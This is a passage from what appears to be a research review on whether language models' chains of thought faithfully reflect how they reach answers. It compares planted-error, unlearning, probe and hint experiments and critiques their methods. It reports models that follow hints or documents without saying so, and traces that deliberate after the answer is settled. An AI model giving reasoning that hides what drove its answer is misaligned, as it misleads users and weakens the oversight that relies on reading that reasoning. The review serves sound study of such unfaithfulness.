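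score = N × (1 − S)

The score is 1 if every step is necessary and none is enough on its own, and 0 if no step is necessary or every step is enough on its own. The table gives results for film reviews, which the models had to label positive or negative, and for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Necessity, reviews | Sufficiency, reviews | Necessity, mathematics | Sufficiency, mathematics |
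|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Grok-4, reasoning mode | 1.4% | 96.8% | 15.7% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most of these models write decorative reasoning, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes a model use its steps. The result for o4-mini, their best example, is hard to believe. When o4-mini was shown the whole review and one of its own sentences, it gave its original label only 1.6% of the time, whereas a coin toss would match that label about half the time. Most likely, the model often gave no answer that the software could read. The researchers had already fixed a similar fault in reading answers about news topics, which lowered Claude's measured necessity from 73% to 3.5%.

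The low scores are more credible, but they do not show that the model could have reached its answers without the chains. Later steps in a finished chain often repeat the results of earlier ones. In the television problem, deleting the sentence that says 30% of people own a set could leave the answer unchanged, because the multiplication after it repeats the figure. The model may still have needed that sentence to write the multiplication. Deleting sentences from a finished chain tests what the model needs to read off the answer, which may be much less than it needed to work it out.

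### Planted errors and task difficulty

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, avoided this problem by removing everything after the altered step. They took chains that had led to right answers, put an error in one step and had the model continue from there. They then sorted more than 21,000 continuations written by Gemma-2-9B into those that ignored the error, corrected it openly, or followed it to a wrong answer.

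| Questions | Accuracy before the error | Ignored the error | Corrected it openly | Followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU, exam questions | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, difficult reasoning | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Gemma followed planted errors more often on harder tasks, which agrees with Lanham and colleagues' finding that reliance was greatest where their model did worst unaided. The table's comparison is not quite fair, because the GSM8K errors were wrong numbers and the others were false statements. Jia and Mu also tried false statements on GSM8K, and Gemma followed only 6.5% of them. It followed 64.5% of wrong numbers in the multi-step arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard. Llama-3.1-8B showed a broadly similar pattern, with rates of 12.4%, 62.8% and 65.5% on the three sets. A distilled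 DeepSeek-R1 model followed at most 16.8% of errors, and its rates did not rise steadily with difficulty.

Some figures depend on the grading. Two people who checked a random sample found that Gemma followed the error in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% under the original labels. That was still above the rates they found for MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (0%). How often errors were ignored rather than openly corrected is much less certain. When Jia and Mu changed the instructions to the labelling model, the share of errors labelled as ignored, among those that were not followed, ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%.

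Gemma followed errors planted early in a chain more often than those planted late, at 33.5% for errors a quarter of the way through and 22.5% for errors three-quarters through. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that the last line was important, because their models received a finished trace, whereas Gemma still had to write the remaining steps and could build on an early error.

### Recovering openly or silently

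Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, examined how older models recover from planted errors. They changed a number in a correct solution to a mathematics word problem, let the model continue, and had people read every response. They counted a recovery as faithful if the text showed the correction, for instance by noting the error or redoing the calculation, and as unfaithful if the right answer appeared without any such sign.

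Models with similar accuracy differed widely in how often their text showed them recovering from an error. When a number in a GSM8K solution was too large by 101, GPT-4 reached the right answer 97.8% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 89.7%. GPT-4's text showed the recovery in 81.1% of all responses and Claude's in 1.8%, so Claude's solutions usually went from a wrong number to a right answer without showing a correction.

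GPT-4 recovered most often when the correct number appeared earlier in the text. On GSM8K, it recovered from 95.0% of errors in copying a number from the question or an earlier step, 78.6% of errors in a new calculation, and 26.5% of calculation errors that the chain then repeated. A model can therefore use the original context to override its written steps. Li, Cao and colleagues inferred the same from the incomplete chains in their audit.

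*RFEval* plants whole arguments instead of single errors. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, had OpenAI's o3 write a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer to each of 7,186 problems. They placed the argument at the start of the model's thinking section and let the model continue. Twelve open reasoning models took the test, and each response had to meet three conditions to count as faithful:

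- The model's original reasoning and answer agree, or it explains any change of position.
- The same is true after the flawed argument.
- The flawed argument changes the conclusion of the reasoning or the final answer.

By this standard, 49.7% of the results were unfaithful. Qwen3-32B was the most faithful, at 73.3%, and Magistral-Small the least, at 26.1%. Most failures came from inconsistency after the flawed argument. Faithfulness was lowest for code (24.2%) and mathematics (28.1%) and highest for legal questions (70.2%). Han and colleagues suggest that models have to repair an error in a mathematics problem, and often do so silently, while they can defend more than one position on a legal question.

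### Unusual text, rightful corrections and redundant steps

In all these tests, the altered chain may not reveal how the model normally reasons, because the model would seldom write such text and its strangeness may itself change the response. Yee and colleagues found direct evidence of this when they planted an error and also randomly replaced ten letters or other non-numerical characters in the preceding text. Claude 3 Opus's recovery rate on GSM8K rose from 69.6% to 98.6%, and almost all of the increase came from silent recoveries. The damaged text apparently made the model rely less on the chain, so a clumsy edit could make a chain look less influential than it normally is.

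Jia and Mu answer part of this objection. They found that words from the planted step reappeared more often in continuations that ended in a wrong answer than in those that ignored the error, so the model was using the false content, not merely reacting to odd text. Li and colleagues' main experiment answers the objection better, because the model wrote each trace and nobody edited it. The trace is still unusual in that its contents do not match the evidence beside it, but the experiment is meant to study that mismatch, which can arise in practice whenever a document changes.

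A model may also be right to reject a planted mistake. In Lanham and colleagues' test, a model that notices the mistake, says so and returns to its original answer looks the same as one that never used the chain. Yee and colleagues avoid this confusion by reading the responses. Jia and Mu try to avoid it too, but their labels for open correction are too unstable to be conclusive. A model that openly corrects the planted argument passes *RFEval*'s consistency test, but if it returns to its original conclusion and answer, it fails the requirement that the argument change something. The benchmark would then penalise it for catching and explaining an error. Most of the failures in *RFEval* came from inconsistency, though, so such cases cannot account for them.

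Li and colleagues count following the current evidence as a separate result, not as a sign of unfaithfulness, so they do not penalise a model for correcting an outdated reasoning trace.

Redundancy is the hardest part of the objection to meet. If several steps support the same answer, a model may use them all and still give that answer when one is removed. Basu and Chakraborty try to rule this out by arguing that if a model has k independent routes to an answer, removing a step can disrupt at most 1/k of them, so necessity should be at most 1/k. GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% on film reviews would then imply at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd.

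The calculation gets the bound backwards, because if necessity is at most 1/k, a necessity of 0.1% means that k is at most 1,000, not at least 1,000. Two routes would be enough to explain the result, since the model can still reach the answer by one when the other fails. When a review calls a film "very, very slow", for example, the model can get the answer from the review itself or from the chain.

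Their experiment with invented reviews is more informative. When a review contained a single clue, deleting a step changed the answer 3–18% of the time in three models whose reasoning they had classed as decorative. When the clues conflicted, as in a film with terrible acting but a beautiful story, the figure rose to 28–35%. The models depended more on individual steps when the other steps no longer supported the same answer, as one would expect if redundant steps had hidden some of that dependence in the single-clue reviews.

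Li and colleagues' experiment also reduces the problem by using conflicting sources. The trace and the evidence support different answers, so the model cannot reach the same answer from either. The design still cannot show which earlier steps the model used to write the trace.

### Influence without an accurate account

A changed answer shows that the chain influenced the answer, but the chain may still leave out what shaped its own steps. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, measured how probable a model's final answer was before the chain and after each step. In distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger reasoning model, the final answer differed from the model's initial choice in 65% of cases. The figure was 25% for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 24% for models that had reasoning training themselves.

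They then looked at cases in which a hint in the prompt had changed the answer. Some distilled models wrote chains that never mentioned using the hint, yet the chain influenced the answer, since the hinted answer became more probable as the chain went on. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, the chain sometimes did mention using the hint but barely changed the probability of the hinted answer, because the hint had already made that answer likely.

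Like a hint, a memorised fact might shape the steps of a chain without appearing in them, and the answer might then depend on those steps. In that case, deleting the steps would change the answer but would not reveal the fact that shaped them.

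## Measurements inside the model: how memory and context compete before and during the chain

To detect a memorised fact that shapes a chain without appearing in it, researchers have to measure the network's internal activity. The network, a transformer, passes text through a stack of layers. Each token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that every layer updates. Attention heads, many to a layer, carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Feed-forward layers process each token separately and appear to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. At layer ℓ, the network adds the output of the heads, a, and of the feed-forward layer, m, to the hidden state x:

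x_ℓ = x_(ℓ−1) + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

After the last layer, the network turns the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. Each component adds its output to that same hidden state, so one component can push towards "Paris" while another pushes towards "Rome", and the stronger total push determines the next word.

Researchers find the components responsible in two main ways. They can switch a component off, for instance by setting its output to zero, or they can use activation patching, in which they run the model on two prompts and copy a component's output from one run into the other. If the answer changes, the component contributed to it.

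### Heads for memory and heads for context

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" They used only countries whose capitals the models knew. They blocked attention between chosen words at successive layers and found that the models first pass information about the question to the final token, then bring in an answer in later layers. In those later layers, some attention heads, called memory heads, retrieve "Paris" from the word "France", while others, called context heads, copy "Rome" from the false statement.

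Jin and colleagues found that removing the attention heads that favoured either memory or context made models rely more on the other source. Across eight models, removing context heads raised the share of memorised answers about capitals from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing memory heads raised the share of context answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. They describe the heads as universal, which is too strong, because removing the heads found on capitals raised GPT-2 XL's share of memorised answers only from 37.2% to 50.9% on a set of questions about countries. They also did not test what other abilities the models lost.

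Memory can influence an answer even when the model copies the word from the context. When the prompt contained one true and one false statement about a capital, GPT-2 XL gave the true answer 97.6% of the time. It copied that answer from the true statement instead of recalling it from the country's name. Memory presumably determined which statement it copied. A chain that cited only the true statement would omit why the model chose that statement.

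Recalling a fact seems to involve more of the network than copying one from the context. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) looked for circuits (sets of connected components that carry out a task) in Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3. To make the models answer from context, they edited a passage to put Seattle's Space Needle in New York. To make them answer from memory, they replaced "Seattle" with a dash. They then replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a run on an unrelated passage and question until the model stopped giving its original answer.

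| | Answers from the context | Answers from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads they had to patch | About 10 | More than 30 |
| Attention layers they had to patch | 4–5 | More than 15 |
| Role of feed-forward layers | Small in Vicuna and Phi-3, but one layer mattered greatly in Llama-3-8B | Important in all three models |

The most important components for context answers and memorised answers overlapped little. Patching about ten heads cut the average probability of the context answer to below 5%, so the models needed those heads, but this does not show that the ten could produce the answer on their own. The dash also did not supply an answer that competed with the memorised one, so the experiment examined the two routes separately and provides less evidence about what happens when they conflict.

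### One conflict circuit or many?

A head's effect can change with the wording of the prompt, so the labels "memory head" and "context head" do not always describe fixed roles. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) ranked heads in a small Gemma model by how much removing each one raised the probability of the context's answer when the context was a single false sentence. When a coherent passage made the same false claim, two of the top four heads had the opposite effect when removed. Removing one of them raised the probability by 0.13 with the single sentence and lowered it by 0.17 with the passage.

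The effects of removing components were also not additive. With a false passage in the prompt, the probability of the memorised answer was 0.03. It rose to 0.12 when Li and colleagues removed the most helpful component and to 0.24 when they removed the top three, but was only 0.14 when they removed the top ten. Later components respond to what earlier ones add to the hidden state, so removing an earlier component changes what the later ones do. Fouilhé and colleagues take this work to mean that intervening on a single head may not steer a model reliably.

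Conflicts between two memorised facts also provide little evidence that a single circuit settles every conflict. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained four models on biographies of invented people, half of whom had two contradictory entries, such as different universities. For each of these people, they chose the 30 heads that contributed most to the model's answer. Replacing those heads' output with output from a copy of the model trained without the contradictions switched the answer in 68.1–97.8% of cases. When they instead replaced the output of heads that ranked highly for at least half of the people, the answer switched in only 4.7–51.5% of cases.

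Pham and colleagues suggest that a separate circuit retrieves each fact and the stronger signal determines the answer. Their comparison is uneven, because the shared sets contained only 5 to 27 heads, and they say a better search might find a common circuit. Conflicts between memory and context may also work differently, since a model can copy the context's answer from the prompt.

### What instruction tuning changes

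Instruction tuning is further training that turns a base model, which continues text, into one that follows requests. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their tuned versions and found that the tuned versions were less likely to follow a false claim in the prompt when the claim was a single sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball." One might have expected tuning to make models defer to the prompt more. The table shows how often the models followed the claim.

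| Model | One sentence, base | One sentence, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Tuning seems to have adjusted the strength of existing heads without replacing them. Eight to ten of the ten heads with the most influence on the choice between the two answers were the same before and after tuning, depending on the model and type of text. Only two or three heads per model family switched between favouring memory and favouring context. The connections between components changed more than the heads did, at least in Qwen and Gemma.

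Pandere and colleagues switched off the five strongest context heads and confirmed that these heads affect the answer. Context-following fell by 31 to 83 percentage points in the base models and by 10 to 34 points in the tuned models, which followed the context less to begin with. Switching off five random heads from the same part of the network changed context-following by 3 points or less on average.

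The fall in context-following is less general than the table suggests. The single-sentence prompts repeated the opening of the false claim ("Lionel Messi plays the sport of"), so a model could follow the context by repeating the claim, and base models may be more inclined to do this. The tuned models also received these prompts without their usual chat formatting. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 almost always followed a single false sentence placed before an ordinary question.

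All three model pairs were small, with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and every answer was a single token. About 70% of the items for Llama and Qwen were about which sport an athlete plays. Most of this work on circuits has similar limits and covers only one short answer, whereas a model that writes a chain must choose between memory and context at many points. The studies of chains below track answers before or during reasoning, but they do not give the model a document that contradicts its memory.

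### Confidence before the chain

What a model would answer without reasoning is related to the chain it then writes. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, call this initial inclination a belief, B, and divide the process into two stages:

P(C, A | Q, B) = P(C | Q, B) · P(A | Q, C, B)

The belief B can affect both which chain C the model writes and how the model uses that chain to choose the answer A. Wan and colleagues estimated B from the probability the model gave each option when it answered a multiple-choice question directly. They measured its strength by the entropy of those probabilities, so a model that put nearly all the probability on one option had a strong belief.

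One study tested Mistral-7B on commonsense questions. When the model was confident in its initial answer, it wrote shorter chains that concentrated on that answer and gave fewer reasons to reject the others. These chains more often supported the initial answer, even when it was wrong. When the model then used the chain to answer the question, the chain's qualities had less bearing on how much the answer changed if the model had been confident than if it had been unsure.

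These correlations alone do not establish bias, because a model may be confident when a question is easy, and an easy question needs only a short explanation. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Mistral and OLMo2-7B exchanged chains. Wan and colleagues selected chains that contained enough information to answer the question and contradicted the receiving model's first choice. The receiving model accepted the chain's answer in 38–51% of cases when its belief was strong and in 57–83% when its belief was weak.

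Writing a chain helped some models more when the prompt included the relevant facts. On StrategyQA, it raised Mistral's accuracy by 3.5 points when the model had to recall the facts and by 7.4 points when the prompt included them. Llama3-8B showed a similar difference, but OLMo2-7B gained slightly less with the facts than without them. An initial belief may influence the reasoning more when a model has to recall the facts, but the results are too mixed to show this.

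### Making a model forget one step

If a model really relies on a stored fact that its chain states, making it forget the fact should change its answer. Tutek and colleagues tested this with four models of about 3 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of multiple-choice questions, using up to 250 questions from each. They kept only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without a chain, then followed this procedure:

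1. Split the chain into sentences.
2. Take one sentence and train a copy of the model for five rounds to make its content words less probable. Update only part of the feed-forward layers, and penalise changes to how the model writes steps from other chains.
3. Ask the question again without a chain.
4. Repeat with a fresh copy of the original model for each sentence.

They counted a chain as faithful if forgetting any of its steps changed the answer. They also scored each step by how much probability the original answer A lost when the model's weights changed from θ to θ′:

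score = p_θ(A | Q) − p_θ′(A | Q)

When asked to answer without a chain, the model can't read the forgotten fact in its earlier text. For comparison, the researchers also planted mistakes in the written chains, as Lanham and colleagues had done. The ranges below cover the four models.

| Questions | Answer changed after forgetting a step | Answer changed after a planted mistake |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 39.1–64.4% | 16.2–31.6% |
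| OpenbookQA, elementary science | 44.3–68.6% | 18.0–45.9% |
| Sports, plausibility of sports statements | 29.3–64.9% | 29.9–65.5% |
| StrategyQA, several facts per question | 22.2–71.0% | 30.2–49.7% |

Making a model forget a reasoning step changed more answers than planting a mistake in the chain did in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. A model can often repair a damaged chain from memory, which would explain why planted mistakes changed fewer answers on the science questions. After forgetting a step, the models also tended to write different arguments. In cases where a model gave the same changed answer with and without writing a new chain, GPT-4o-mini judged that 67–94% of the new chains supported a different answer from the old ones.

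Three controls checked that the training had removed the step without damaging the rest of the model. The probability of the unwanted sentence fell by 19–72% on average. On 20 other questions from the same set, 94.8–99.5% of answers stayed the same. Accuracy on MMLU exam questions fell by at most 0.3 points.

Even small side effects matter because each chain has several chances to count as faithful. The chains averaged about five steps in the sample used for the MMLU check. For Mistral on the sports questions, each round of forgetting changed 5.2% of the answers to other questions. If such changes were random, five separate attempts would change an answer at least once about 23% of the time, compared with the 45% observed. For Llama-3-8B on ARC-Challenge, the same calculation gives about 8%, compared with 40% observed. Side effects could therefore account for some of the changes, but probably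 not most. Some side effects are also legitimate, since another sports question may depend on the forgotten fact.

Tutek and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.935) between how thoroughly a model forgot a step and how often its answer changed, and they take this as a sign that the chains are generally faithful. But training a model more forcefully to forget a step also does more damage elsewhere in the model, so answers would change more often even if the step had played no part. When an answer stays the same, the training may have failed, the model may have another way to reach the answer, or the step may not have mattered.

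The test shows that the model's direct answer depends on knowledge stated in the chain. It cannot show that writing the chain helped, because the model gave the same answer without one. Tutek and colleagues excluded cases where reasoning changed the answer from the test.

People were poor judges of which steps mattered. Participants rated how well a highlighted step supported the model's answer in 100 examples, and their ratings barely correlated (0.15) with the effect of making the model forget that step. The correlation rose to 0.27 when Tutek and colleagues excluded steps whose removal made the original answer more likely. This illustrates Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausible and faithful explanations.

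### Answers readable before the chain reveals them

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tracked when the final answer became readable as two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, wrote their traces. They used two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, mainly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that often need several steps. At successive points in each trace, they tried to predict the answer the model would eventually give, whether or not it was correct. They did this in three ways:

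- **Probe:** a simple classifier, trained on the model's internal activity during other MMLU questions, predicted the final answer from activity up to that point.
- **Forced answer:** they cut the trace short and made the model choose an option at once.
- **Chain reader:** Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text written so far and named the answer it indicated, or replied that it did not yet indicate one.

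On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the trace, while the chain reader needed much more text. On GPQA, all three started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly each method's accuracy rose. A value near zero in the table means the chain reader's accuracy rose at about the same rate as the other method's.

| Model and questions | Probe and chain reader | Forced answer and chain reader |
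|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between recall and multi-step questions is very clear in DeepSeek-R1 and weaker in GPT-OSS. Model size may also matter. In distilled models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the answer to an MMLU question was harder to predict at the start than in the full DeepSeek-R1. The smallest model began near chance, but the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models differed little from one another.

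Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model keeps deliberating in writing after becoming confident in its answer. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% throughout. In one of their examples, the question was what "New World Order" meant. The probe's confidence was over 90% from the start, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times.

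Some of the apparent deliberation was real. The model reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realisation in 2.0% of steps in the consistently confident traces, against 4.5% in the others. But these steps did not reliably coincide with shifts in the probe. In DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were more common after a shift, but the pattern differed for GPQA and for GPT-OSS.

Much of the later text was not needed to reach the right answer. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence and used the probe's answer, they kept 97% of its MMLU accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA, an 80% threshold also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved 50% of the tokens. Checking an answer the model is already confident about may still be worthwhile, and a long check is misleading only if the trace presents the answer as undecided.

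### Readable answers and answers in use

The answer researchers read from a model's activity may not be the one the model is using. A probe might combine clues that the model has not yet combined. A forced answer shows what the model would choose if it had to stop, which doesn't mean it had already settled on that answer. The probe's confidence can also be temporary. In another of Boppana and colleagues' examples, about Python syntax, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that was right for Python 2. At step 38 of the trace, the model wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe changed to a different answer.

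Basu and colleagues found attention heads that focus strongly on the answer in a passage even when the model answers from memory. In such cases the model has located the passage's answer but gives another, so finding that answer in its internal activity would not show that the model had followed the passage.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated whether early answers affect what the model does. They studied nine open models on seven sets of problems. After each reasoning step, they converted the hidden state directly into next-token probabilities, a method called the logit lens, and counted the model as committed if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3. On 61.9% of steps, this measure agreed with whether the text had already stated the correct answer. In 58.0% of the mismatches, the step barely changed the measured probability.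 Li and colleagues interpret these steps as text written after the model had settled on its answer.

The measure is crude because it tracks the correct answer even when the model will give a wrong one, and because the text may mention the correct answer before the model chooses it. On one set of exam questions, agreement was 89.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, 19.3% for Qwen2.5-14B and 89.7% for Qwen2.5-32B. Such a large variation within one model family looks more like an artifact of the measurement than a difference in reasoning.

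To test for a causal effect, Li and colleagues removed the part of the hidden state that points towards the answer's token. In the most affected case, this changed 55% of a model's answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. This result is weak evidence of an early decision, because the network uses the same direction to produce the answer token at the end, and the 55% figure comes from the intervention strength with the largest effect.

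Their other test is more convincing. When they replaced the text of steps that seemed to follow commitment, accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. The models apparently did not need the wording of those later steps to reach the right answer, even though the steps read like ordinary reasoning.

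## Comparing stated reasons with actual influences: do models say that memory and context disagreed?

When an answer is readable in a model's activity before the chain reveals it, the answer could still have come from memory, the context or something else in the prompt. To find a cause, researchers can change the prompt and see whether the answer changes. They then know at least one thing that influenced the answer, and can check whether the chain mentions it. The usual test has three steps:

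1. Ask a question and record the answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Take the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, and count the chains that acknowledge the hint.

acknowledgment rate = (switches whose chain acknowledges the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

In a knowledge conflict, a document takes the place of the hint. If the document causes the model to abandon a memorised answer, a complete explanation would include the disagreement and the model's reason for following the document.

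### Planted hints

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They showed that a suggested answer, or a pattern in the position of the right answers, could sway a model without being mentioned in its chain of thought. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

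*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice exam questions. Different hints claimed that a Stanford professor believed a wrong option was right, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, that an automated grader expected it, or that someone had found it by breaking into the answer key. The hints switched 10,276 answers to the hinted option, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the written reasoning relied on the hint. By this measure, acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

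DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its 2025 rate, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. Some switches may also have happened by chance. Each model answered each question only once without a hint, and a small change to a prompt can alter an answer the model is unsure of. In those cases, a chain of thought that left out the hint would be accurate.

Young also searched the reasoning traces and the final answers separately for words that refer to the hint, such as "professor".

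| Model | Hint mentioned in the trace | Hint mentioned in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Average of all 12 models | 87.5% | 28.6% |

Young goes too far in describing the gap as suppression, because the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a model that replied with a single letter would score zero without concealing anything. The gap still matters to users who see only the answer, because with several of these models they would almost never learn about the hint.

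### Mentioning a hint without admitting its influence

A model can mention a hint and still give a misleading account of its effect. Suppose it writes that a professor favours option B, then writes that it will work the problem out independently, and gives an argument that ends at B. A keyword search would count this as acknowledging the hint, but a stricter judge might not, because the reasoning presents the agreement with the professor as a coincidence.

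In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A keyword search alone gave an acknowledgment rate of 74.4%. Passing the cases it missed to a panel of three language models raised the rate to 82.6%, while scoring with Claude Sonnet 4 gave 69.7%. These last two methods differed more on the professor hint, where the search and panel gave 97.3% and Claude gave 53.9%. In 883 of the 2,034 professor cases, the search and panel found an acknowledgment and Claude did not, while the reverse happened only twice.

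The choice of judge therefore changes the conclusions as well as the percentages. *Lie to Me* suggests that models acknowledge social pressure, such as an expert's opinion, least readily. Claude's verdicts support this, but by the other method, models acknowledged the professor hint most often of the five. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by one method and seventh by the other. Neither study compared the judges with human labels, so it is unclear which judge is more accurate.

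### Cues in retrieved material

Most hint tests put the hint in the user's message, but a model that searches documents or reads email receives information through tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models the same text both in the user's message and through a tool. The text revealed a user preference, such as liberal or conservative politics, and the task invited an opinion, for instance on a county's vote about resettling refugees. The researchers checked whether the answer suited the preference and whether the model stated in its trace that it was tailoring the answer.

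When their answers suited the preference, all 15 models acknowledged tailoring them less often if the cue came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Models also acknowledged tailoring less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as a browsing history, than when they received a summary of it.

These results suggest that models may acknowledge the influence of retrieved documents less often than hint tests imply, but the results concern opinions, not facts. Some of the matches between answers and user preferences may also be coincidences. Each preference has only two sides, so a model that ignored the tool result would still match the user's preference some of the time and would have no influence to acknowledge. Answers matched the preference in only 43–58% of cases, depending on the condition, so many of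 the matches could be coincidences.

Telling the models to attribute relevant information to its source did not reliably help. Gema and colleagues measured how often an answer matched the preference without the model saying it had tailored the answer. The instruction narrowed the difference in this rate between the two routes in seven models and widened it in four. In the three Qwen models, the difference narrowed mainly because unacknowledged matches became more common when the cue was in the user's message.

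### Opposite answers from similar reasoning

Unlike a hint, which the researcher adds, a memorised fact is already in the model and can be strong or weak. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested whether chains of thought reflect this difference in strength, building on the earlier finding that models hold on to well-known facts more firmly. It used 200 PopQA questions, 100 about very popular subjects and 100 about obscure ones. Each question came with a false answer of the right type, such as the name of a different film director. The study tested eight models, counting Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice each, with thinking on and off.

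| Condition | What the model received |
|---|---|
| Conversation | The question, its own earlier answer, and a new message citing a source that disagreed |
| Document only | The false document and an instruction to answer only from it |
| Own knowledge | The same document, a warning that it might contain errors, and an instruction to answer from the model's own knowledge |

In every condition, the models had to reason step by step, rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and then answer. They almost always obeyed the instruction to use only the document, as in Jeripity Venkata's earlier test. Under that instruction, they gave the document's answer 97.8% of the time on average and never gave the correct one.

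To see whether reasoning changes along with the answer, Jeripity Venkata compared the conversation and own-knowledge conditions on the obscure questions. In 71 cases, about a fifth of those compared, the same model followed the document in one condition and kept to the correct answer in the other. Software removed phrases about sources from the chains, such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge". It then converted each chain into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings u and v:

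similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Identical texts have a similarity score of 1. Chains on the same question averaged 0.784 when they led to opposite answers and 0.817 when they led to the same answer. Chains from randomly paired questions averaged 0.140. Jeripity Venkata concludes that most of a chain displays knowledge and hardly changes with the decision, so people monitoring a model should not rely on its argument.

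### The two accounts of Tsutomu Seki

One question asked for the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese amateur astronomer, and the false document described him as a politician. In the conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled that Seki had co-discovered Comet Ikeya–Seki in 1965 and also taught the guitar. It suggested that another person of the same name might be a politician, and followed the document. In the own-knowledge condition, it recalled the same two facts, wrote that "politician" did not fit what it knew, and rejected the document. It rated its confidence at 4 both times. With the phrases about sources removed, the two reasoning chains had a similarity of 0.916.

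The facts Claude recited are true, but they cannot explain why its answers differed. Claude mentioned the conflict in both chains, and the chains differ, as expected, in how it dealt with that conflict. The suggestion about a namesake is more doubtful. Claude could equally have made it in the own-knowledge condition but did not, so it may have come up with the suggestion to justify accepting the document. Two chains are not enough to tell whether it did.

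The similarity scores also can't show whether the reasoning is faithful. The two prompts gave different instructions, which probably caused many of the changes in answer. A faithful chain of thought would therefore mention the instruction or the source the model favoured, but the software removed many of the phrases that would mention them. The remaining text was mostly information about the subject, which should stay the same if the model's knowledge has not changed. Two chains can also differ in one decisive sentence and still have similar embeddings.

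The sample is also small, with no model contributing more than 13 of the 71 pairs and DeepSeek R1 contributing three. The analysis left out responses that matched neither answer, which made up 22–51% of responses to the obscure questions, depending on the model. Many of these were hedges, so they may have been the responses most open about the disagreement. A cleaner experiment would repeat one prompt many times and compare the reasoning chains that led to opposite answers.

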